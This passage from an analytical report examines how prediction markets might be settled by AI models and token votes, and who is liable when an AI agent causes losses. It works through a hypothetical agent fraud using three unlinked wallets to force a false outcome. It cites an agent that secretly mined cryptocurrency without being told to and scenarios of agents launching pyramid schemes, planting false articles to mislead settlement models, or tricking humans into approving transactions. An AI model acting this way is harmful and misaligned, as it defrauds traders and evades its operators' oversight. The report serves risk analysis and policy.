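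| 60% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The 95% threshold protects much better against someone with most of the votes, but worse against the far larger number of people who could get 10%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely anyone is to control a majority.

At UMA, many holders are close to the 5% they would need to protect a wrong answer. The nine wallets that cast about half of all votes average 5.6% each, and the seven largest in the Iran vote averaged 7.2%.

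If honest voters have staked 19.8 million tokens, an outsider could also reach 5% cheaply by staking about 1.04 million more, which cost about $214,000 at December's price. Blocking a result at the 65% threshold would cost $2.2 million.

Overturning a right answer would be much harder. An attacker who staked new tokens alongside the honest ones would need 376 million, about four times as many as are in circulation. Buying 95% of the tokens already staked would cost about $3.9 million, but nearly all the stakers would have to be willing to sell.

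### When honest voters can't reach 95%

A wrong answer could survive even without an attacker. If the threshold applied to all staked tokens, as UMA's does, even a unanimous vote would usually fall short of 95%, since average turnout in 2025 was 92%. Gensyn's formula avoids this by counting only votes cast, but low turnout then makes it cheaper to block a correction.

Honest voters also disagree. The winning side in the Israel and Hezbollah ceasefire market had 87% of the vote, which would not have been enough to overturn the model if it had first answered NO. The majorities in the Strategy and Iran votes, 98.6% and more than 99%, would have been large enough.

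But UMA's reward for choosing the winning side may have enlarged those majorities. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) contrasts such systems with arbitration, which aims to find the right answer through independent judgment. If voters earned the same kind of reward in Gensyn's design, voting against the model would pay only if at least 95% of the vote went against it. Upholding the model's answer would usually be safer, even for a voter who thought it was wrong.

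The assumption that all other voters are honest also fits poorly with Gensyn's own evidence. Gensyn cites a year in which more than 300 disputes involved a voter with an open bet on the market.

### Error rates in disputed markets

An error rate of 5% is probably too low for disputed markets. The models that Wen and colleagues tested on such markets disagreed with UMA's results 10% to 29% of the time. UMA's results may be wrong too, but if they were right, Gensyn's formula would give the most accurate model a threshold of 89.6% and a vulnerability of 9.3%. When Kota's three models disagreed, the majority was wrong 42% of the time. At that error rate, the formula gives a vulnerability of 24.4% and a threshold of 57.8%, which is lower than UMA's current one.

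Gensyn suggests that hard questions tend to attract less trading and so would be less worth manipulating. The Iran and Strategy markets are clear exceptions. Wen and colleagues counted $972 million in trading in disputed markets up to October 2025, before the Iran and Strategy disputes.

People would also dispute more of the model's wrong answers than its right ones. Suppose a model reports on 1,000 markets and gets 50 wrong. If people dispute 45 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the model would be wrong in 45 of the 55 disputes, or 82%, but overturning each answer would still take 95% of the vote.

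Gensyn's formula uses the overall error rate because an attacker can choose to dispute any right answer. This makes sense if attacks are the main danger. If most disputes come from people who have noticed a mistake, a lower threshold would correct more errors.

Gensyn also proposes adjusting the threshold to the model's confidence in each answer. If the model gave its answer an 80% chance of being right, overturning it would take 80% of the vote. This works only if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Kota's results suggest that models can be badly overconfident in hard cases. When his models disagreed despite high average confidence, their majority was right only 57% of the time, so a threshold based on that confidence would have been far too high.

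Gensyn shows that in markets with several possible answers, the design works better if the model's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. With five possible winners, an attacker who bets on one false answer in advance benefits from only a quarter of the errors. At a 5% error rate, this lowers the vulnerability from 4.75% to about 1.2%. A YES-or-NO market has only one wrong answer, so it doesn't get this benefit.

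### How neutral a fixed model is

Fixing the model stops people from changing it to suit their bets, but they can still change what it reads. Gensyn's definition of neutrality doesn't exclude this, because a report counts as neutral if it depends only on the true answer and the state of the world, which includes the news and instrument readings. If a trader plants a false article and the model relies on it, the report is still neutral. But the error rate now depends on what people have bet, and the 4.75% figure no longer applies. Gensyn lists tampering with data sources as a separate problem and leaves its full treatment for later.

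Hall accepts that an attacker may be able to plant stories in smaller news outlets. He also thinks the attacker could try to corrupt the model's training data, though this would be expensive and would have to happen long before the market opened. Publishing the model and prompt in advance also gives an attacker time to test which false articles would work.

Hall considers a predictable model good enough even if it makes mistakes, because traders can account for its known quirks. But the price then partly reflects how traders expect the model to rule, not just how likely the event is. Hall criticizes the same problem in markets that people settle badly.

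A fixed model also gets out of date. If a market stays open for a year, by the time it closes newer models will probably be much better at judging the result, and the company that runs the chosen model may have withdrawn it.

### How Delphi settles its markets

Delphi launched in April 2026 after a trial on a test network, a practice version of a blockchain whose tokens normally have no real value. Gensyn reported "millions" in trading volume for the trial. There appear to be no published figures for trading on the main network or for how often the models settle markets correctly.

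The platform does not seem to include the 95% vote. Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide for the test network, explains that the market's creator runs the prompt through the chosen model, pastes in the response and selects the winning outcome. The guide describes no way for traders to dispute the result.

Creators can choose between two kinds of model. One kind, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6, runs on its company's servers and can search the web, but nobody else can repeat the run and be sure of getting the same output, so a dishonest creator could run the prompt several times and submit the output they liked best.

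The other kind runs in Gensyn's own software and produces a receipt that lets anyone repeat the calculation exactly. The example in Gensyn's *Create a Market* is Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. These models have no internet access, so the creator has to look up the data and add it to the prompt. If the creator of the Paris market entered 1.1 millimetres instead of 0.8, the model would answer YES and the receipt would confirm the calculation. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that the receipt proves the calculation was right but not that the data was. The receipt does show which data the creator used, so a trader could compare the figure with the station's record.

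The creator may have a reason to enter the wrong figure. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that creators supply a market's initial funds and keep a position in it. They also earn 1.5% of the trading volume if they settle the market within 24 hours of its close. If they miss the deadline, they lose their initial funds and all traders get refunds. A creator who put in $100 and lost a $1,000 bet placed from another wallet would therefore be better off letting the deadline pass.

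*Building Delphi* reports that vague prompts led to wrong settlements during the trial, but not how many. Gensyn has since added prompt templates for subjects such as sports and politics, with space for definitions, sources and edge cases. For some markets, outside companies can now run the verifiable models for the creator.

Gensyn also provides software that helps AI agents trade on Delphi. Because the model and prompt are public, an agent could run them itself as evidence comes in and bet on the likely ruling. In a market on an ambiguous event, an agent that knows how the model applies the rules could trade more profitably than one that knows more about the event.

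### GenLayer's panels of models

GenLayer, a blockchain designed for contracts written partly in ordinary language, uses a panel of models instead of a single fixed one. TechBriefly's *AI as arbiter* (2024) reports that GenLayer's developers were already promoting it as a way to settle contested prediction markets.

The network selects a group of validators at random, which makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe. Each validator is a computer running a language model, and the majority decides. If someone appeals, more validators join and the larger group votes again. According to GenLayer, this can continue until they reach consensus or every validator has taken part. Boorghani's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* reports that a decision takes about 100 seconds on average and becomes final after 30 minutes unless someone appeals.

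The validators might all choose the same model, in which case a large panel would add little. GenLayer's chief executive replied that each query uses a new random seed and so produces a different answer. A new seed may change the wording, but it usually doesn't change the verdict. In the repeated runs by Wen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict every time in 96% of markets. GPT-4o did so in only 64%, but a verdict that changes with the seed depends partly on luck.

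Using different models helps more, but less than GenLayer suggests. GenLayer claims that diversity makes a successful attack on several models far less likely, but Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent voters. Appeals have the same limitation because the additional validators may run models that make the same mistakes.

According to an interview in DL News, GenLayer's validators earn rewards for accurate decisions and pay penalties for wrong ones. Unless GenLayer can judge accuracy by something other than the final result, validators will do best by agreeing with that result, as at UMA.

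In July 2026, a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, a standard for settling disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). There appear to be no published figures on how many disputes it has settled or how often its rulings were right.

### Moving from cheap models to people

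Gensyn also suggests resolving markets in stages. A cheap model would answer first, anyone could pay for a more expensive model to review the answer, and token holders would vote only as a last resort. This would be most useful in small markets. A trader with $50 at stake in the Paris market has little reason to risk a $750 deposit on a dispute at UMA, but might pay a few cents for a second opinion.

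Kota's version automatically sends a question to a person when the models disagree or lack confidence, so nobody has to notice a mistake or pay first. The table applies his results to 1,000 questions, with the models settling those on which they agreed most and were most confident.

| Share settled by models | Accuracy of those answers | Wrong answers | Questions left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
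| 50% | 97.47% | 13 | 500 |
| 75% | 90.12% | 74 | 250 |
| 82.3% (all unanimous answers) | 88.34% | 96 | 177 |
| 100% | 82.93% | 171 | 0 |

Polymarket's experienced proposers would make about three mistakes in 1,000 reports, so even with the 50% option, people would need a further chance to challenge the models' answers. Newer models would probably do better than those Kota tested.

A second model is worth paying for only if it catches the first one's mistakes. DeepSeek V3 was right in about 35% of the cases that Kota's OpenAI model got wrong, and Llama was right in only 23% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong. A much stronger model might correct more errors, but if the evidence is missing or false, all the models could fail for the same reason.

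Developers have begun to build such combinations. A hackathon project on Chainlink's website combines automatic price settlement, an AI judge and a way to dispute results, but it has only nine markets, all on a test network.

A ladder would also lower the threshold for the final vote. Token holders would mostly vote on questions where models are unreliable, so Gensyn's formula would give a threshold below 95%. If the models were wrong on 42% of these questions, as on those that divided Kota's three models, 57.8% of the vote should be enough to overturn their answer.

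## Who answers for an anonymous agent

To recover money they lost because an AI agent filed a false report, traders would have to find out who runs the agent, persuade a court that this person is responsible, and collect the money. A blockchain makes each step harder, because software can hold money at an address with no name attached and nobody can reverse its payments.

### Three kinds of harm

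Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent decides to launch a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They use this example to describe three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

People may be unable to stop an autonomous agent or undo what it has done, because its payments are final and its contracts are usually permanent. A pyramid scheme run by such a contract could keep attracting victims after the agent has shut down.

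Blockchain transactions show addresses instead of names, so investigators might not be able to trace a scheme to a particular agent, or even tell whether an agent or a person created it. Marino and Juels point out that this also makes it hard to estimate how much harm agents cause, and therefore to decide how strict the rules for them should be.

Contracts that pay automatically as soon as someone meets their conditions let strangers work for an agent without having to trust it. In the most extreme version of the example, the agent bets on politicians' deaths in a prediction market and then offers a bounty for killing them, and the killer might never learn that the employer was software.

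### Three wallets in the Paris market

A smaller fraud is easier to analyse. Suppose the Paris station recorded 0.8 millimetres of rain, so the true answer is NO, and an agent uses three wallets with no visible link between them to make YES win. The second wallet would need a place on Polymarket's whitelist. At December's price for UMA tokens, the agent risks the following amounts:

| Wallet | What the agent does with it | Loss if NO wins |
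|---|---|---|
| First | Buys 20,000 YES tokens at $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Second | Reports YES | $750 |
| Third | Votes YES with 200,000 staked UMA tokens if there is a vote | $41 |

If YES becomes final, the first wallet collects $20,000, a profit of $18,000. If the attempt fails, the agent loses $2,791. The scheme is profitable on average if it succeeds more than about 13% of the time. The third wallet has only about 1% of the staked tokens, so the scheme succeeds mainly if nobody challenges the report or if other voters misread the rules.

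All three kinds of harm are present. Nobody can reverse the payout. The ledger shows a bettor, a reporter and a voter but not whether they are the same party, and the market's contract pays without checking.

The market on Zelensky's suit shows how hard it is to prove such a link. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side* describes a trader called Insect-Killer, who spent more than $330,000 on YES tokens that could have paid $13.4 million. Someone filed a report eight minutes before the market's deadline, and the guide says only that it was "possibly" Insect-Killer. As the largest bettor, Insect-Killer had an obvious motive to file it, but so did everyone else who held YES tokens.

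### Objections and remedies

Marino and Juels accept that their three categories overstate how much blockchains protect wrongdoers. Besides the controls at exchanges and stablecoin issuers, they cite the public ledger and at least one occasion when Ethereum's users reversed past transactions.

In the Paris case, the issuer of USDC could freeze the first wallet's winnings if alerted in time, but it does not control the UMA tokens. If one exchange account had funded all three wallets, the ledger would show the connection and the exchange might know the owner's name. These safeguards work best against a careless agent, since a careful one would fund its wallets separately.

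Another objection is that agents would only commit familiar blockchain crimes, and a person could indeed run the Paris scheme by hand. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale, make mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. They cite Alibaba researchers who found that an agent they were developing had secretly opened network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An agent might similarly try the Paris scheme in hundreds of small markets without its operator knowing.

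Marino and Juels suggest testing agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before release, including agents without a wallet, because a capable one might learn to open its own. They also recommend more research on spending limits, human co-signatures, reversible transactions and switches that shut down a contract. Exchanges and wallet providers could monitor agents' accounts, and platforms could require proof of human approval for unusual transactions.

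A reversible payout would help the Paris victims most, but honest winners would have to wait until the reversal period ended. A co-signature could stop an agent that acted against its operator's wishes, but not an operator who wanted the false report. Human approval also depends on people checking what they approve, and Marino and Juels warn that an agent might trick them into approving without looking.

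### Who could be responsible

The **operator** chooses the agent's goal, funds its wallet and usually keeps the profit. Olas holds that whoever runs an agent is responsible for it. This seems right for an operator who tells an agent to file false reports. It is harsher on someone who installed Polystrat, kept the default strategy and had no idea how it would behave, although that person would have kept any winnings. Olas benefits from this position because it places responsibility on its users.

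The **developer** is better placed than users to prevent a fault that affects every copy of an agent. If a default setting made thousands of agents report before events were over, the developer could correct it once, whereas each user could only switch off their own agent. But other people can modify published code, and its developer may not know who runs it.

The **model provider** can close an agent's account, unless the operator runs a downloaded copy of the model. But the provider may have little reason to suspect anything. A request to interpret the rules of a market on whether it will rain looks the same whether or not the agent plans to report the answer honestly.

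The market platform is easy to find, has money and controls much of the process. If courts made Polymarket pay for every false result, it would have a strong reason to decide disputes itself instead of leaving them to token holders.

The **token voters** decide, but most can argue that the result would have been the same without their vote. When 98% of the vote goes one way, this is true of almost all of them, including the owner of the agent's third wallet.

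### When nobody can find an operator

If hardware seals the agent's keys and nobody admits to running it, victims could still look for whoever funded it, approves its updates or supplies its computing power. Marino and Juels note that suppliers may not know their customer is an agent. A supplier would be hard to blame for a fraud it knew nothing about, but easier to blame if it kept serving the agent after a warning.

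Even if a court ruled against such an agent, nobody could make it sign a payment to its victims. The issuer of USDC might be able to confiscate the winnings, but not after the agent has exchanged them for a currency without an issuer, such as ether. The best time to protect the traders is therefore before the payout, when someone can dispute the report or Polymarket can correct the result.

### The lawsuit over the Strategy market

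A current lawsuit could show whether a platform is responsible for a result that token holders chose. William Wood and Thomas Bush, who bought YES in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, sued on 3 July 2026 in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, a trial court. The Defiant lists the defendants as Adventure One QSS and Blockratize, the companies that do business as Polymarket, and Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, and chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber.

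The plaintiffs accuse Polymarket of breaking its contract with traders, acting in bad faith, enriching itself unjustly, and violating New York's laws on deceptive practices and false advertising. They want $1 for each of their YES tokens, further damages, and an injunction. Their main argument, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), is that Polymarket advertised rules fixed in advance but later issued a note requiring public confirmation of the sale by the deadline.

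Neither article names a UMA token holder among the defendants. This is understandable, because traders have an agreement with Polymarket but not with the anonymous voters. Polymarket could respond that the voters made the decision, almost unanimously. The plaintiffs might then need to show that the note influenced the vote. The market on Trump and Xi would help them, because dozens of voters there changed sides after Polymarket published its view.

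The case appears to have no published ruling yet. The plaintiffs' complaint is about Polymarket's own conduct, so even a ruling in their favor would not settle whether Polymarket must compensate traders for a stranger's false report.

### What US regulators require

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, relies heavily on exchanges to prevent manipulation. Registered exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and they must monitor trading and settlement, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*. A contract that depended on one unguarded weather sensor would be hard to defend under these rules. However, exchanges can certify their own contracts as compliant, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains.

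The CFTC's 2020 rules on automated trading also place the duty on exchanges, which must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. These requirements apply to both simple scripts and AI agents.

The CFTC has issued several measures on prediction markets in 2026:

- In March, it asked exchanges to consult regulators before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading, as Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports.
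- In November, it approved a rule on data reporting. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that the rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities and applies from 29 January 2027. The announcement in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) limits it to certain contracts in which traders put up their full possible loss in advance.
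- On 4 December, it approved a rule on how it will judge contracts involving terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. It concerns which markets an exchange may offer, so it would not determine who answers for a false report.

The identity rule would not reveal who owned the three wallets in the Paris case, because Polymarket's blockchain platform is not a registered US exchange. The newsletter writer Molly White writes that the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop offering unregistered contracts to US customers. Polymarket returned to the US with a registered exchange at the end of 2025. Sweet (2026) reports in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* that executives describe this exchange as walled off from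 the international platform, and that Americans have regularly found ways around the ban on using the international platform.

Prosecutors can still pursue individuals. AlienWP's *Polymarket and Kalshi Under Regulatory Scrutiny Over Trading and Dispute Resolution* reports federal charges against a US Army soldier for betting on prediction markets with classified information. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* covers a former Google engineer accused of using the company's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The engineer's lawyers are considering several defences. In insider trading cases, investigators can start with the limited number of people who knew the secret. A false report about rain in Paris requires no secret, so investigators would have many more suspects.

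If investigators found the agent's operator, they might still have to prove intent. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule covers intentional or reckless manipulation. An operator who told the agent to file a false report would clearly have acted intentionally. If the operator asked only for profit and the agent devised the scheme, the CFTC would probably have to argue that giving the agent so much freedom was reckless.

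### Rulings on software and token holders

Blaming the software is a weak defence in the places where tribunals or lawmakers have addressed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Both support Olas's view that operators are responsible, but the California law also covers developers, and plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

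US courts have also considered the liability of token holders. In 2023, a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, a trading service that its token holders governed by vote, to pay a penalty of $643,542. Ooki DAO did not defend itself, so the court did not hear the opposing arguments in full. In 2024, another judge of the same court let a lawsuit proceed against several large investors in Lido DAO on the theory that they were partners in the business.

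These cases concerned people who allegedly used their tokens to help run a business. UMA's holders also vote on how UMA operates, but a trader who sued them over a disputed market would have to show that judging an outcome creates a similar responsibility. The trader would also have to find out who the holders were.

### Slashing and the Zelensky dispute

Bonds and slashing don't require anyone's name, because they take money that an address has already deposited. In the Paris case, the reporter would lose $750 and the voter $41, but only if the lie fails. If YES wins, UMA returns the reporter's deposit and rewards the voter, while traders who bought 20,000 NO tokens at $0.90 lose $18,000. If the scheme fails, the agent can try again from new addresses, although it may have to earn another place on the whitelist.

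UMA's users have asked for heavier penalties when they suspect bad faith. *Call for Slashing*, a July 2025 post on UMA's forum, concerned the vote on the report filed just before the suit market's deadline. It complained that many voters were choosing "too early" although the deadline had since passed, and described this as possible coordinated manipulation. If "too early" won, the post asked UMA to audit everyone who had voted for it and prepare to slash or remove those who had acted in bad faith.

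The author had misunderstood the rules. Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote* explains that UMA judges a report as of when the proposer filed it. The deadline had not passed then, so voters could choose only YES or "too early". Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the result as 93.76% for "too early", so slashing everyone who chose it would have punished nearly all the voters for following the rules. UMA's list of forum topics shows no replies to the post.

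A companion post, *Proposal*, recommended slashing people who misused the "too early" answer. It claimed that they currently risked nothing, although UMA fines voters for choosing any losing answer. The only reply rejected the idea as unworkable and noted that the author had admitted to writing the post with ChatGPT.

Slashing did affect the next vote on the suit, but in a way that raises doubts about its value. UMA.rocks announced that it would vote to split the payout equally, then switched to NO a day later because it feared slashing. NO won with 93.25% of the vote. The penalty encouraged a large voter to join the expected winner, whatever its members thought about the evidence.

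A voter can also keep their choice secret by accepting the fine. Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction* describes a holder called BornTooLate, who had about 2 million UMA tokens in each of three wallets. BornTooLate submitted sealed votes from all three but opened only one. Some people suspected that the three votes differed and that BornTooLate had opened the one most likely to win.

Leaving two votes sealed would not have reduced the fine, which was about 4,000 tokens, the same as for two losing votes. But because the votes stayed sealed, there was no public record of how those two wallets had voted, so even the kind of audit the forum post demanded could not have shown whether BornTooLate had acted in bad faith.

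### Agent registries and proof of personhood

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would make agents easier to recognise. Marino and Juels describe it as a layer of trust meant to encourage agents to do business on Ethereum. An agent gets an entry in a public registry, and other registries record customer feedback and checks of its work.

A registry entry identifies an agent but doesn't have to name its operator. A registry can damage a dishonest agent's reputation, but it can't repay victims unless someone also requires agents to post a deposit. An agent could avoid a bad record by registering again or using unregistered wallets. It could also buy an entry with a good record, because entries are transferable tokens. If Polymarket required agents to register before proposing outcomes, an agent could evade the rule by posing as a human.

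Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a distinct human. The company behind World, for example, scans people's irises so that each person can get only one credential. If UMA required such a credential, the owner of a hundred voting wallets would need other people's help to pass as a hundred people.

However, a credential wouldn't show whether its owner had let an agent decide the vote. It wouldn't recover any money, or give victims a name if the scheme protected people's privacy. An operator could also pay other people for the use of their credentials.

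Checking real names does not fully solve the problem, because criminals can use someone else's. The Block's *Polymarket faced $10 million fraud attempt as its CEO pushed growth* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of Polymarket's registered US exchange. In February 2026, fraudsters tried to steal at least $10 million by betting with stolen debit cards. In July, hackers took over nearly 500 accounts using stolen Social Security numbers and other personal data. Polymarket said it had since strengthened its systems. If an agent traded through a stolen account, the exchange's records would lead investigators to the victim.

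### Conflict-of-interest rules for voters

UMA could also bar people from voting on markets where they have bets. According to *Strange Judges*, Scout defends betting and voting on the same market, claiming that people without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

Regulated exchanges can enforce rules like this more easily because they know who their customers are. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that Kalshi now verifies the employment of traders in sensitive markets. UMA would have to look for connections between voting and trading wallets. The Wall Street Journal has already linked most active voters to Polymarket accounts, so the rule could identify many of them at first. It would also give voters who want to evade it a reason to bet from a separate wallet, as the Paris agent does.

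If UMA could take the Paris voter's entire stake, the agent would risk about $41,000 from its third wallet instead of $41. The $18,000 fraud would then be unprofitable, even if YES were certain to win, as long as the chance of detection was above about 44%. But a mistaken link between two wallets would cost an innocent voter the same $41,000, so UMA would need much stronger evidence than the person who made the slashing call had.
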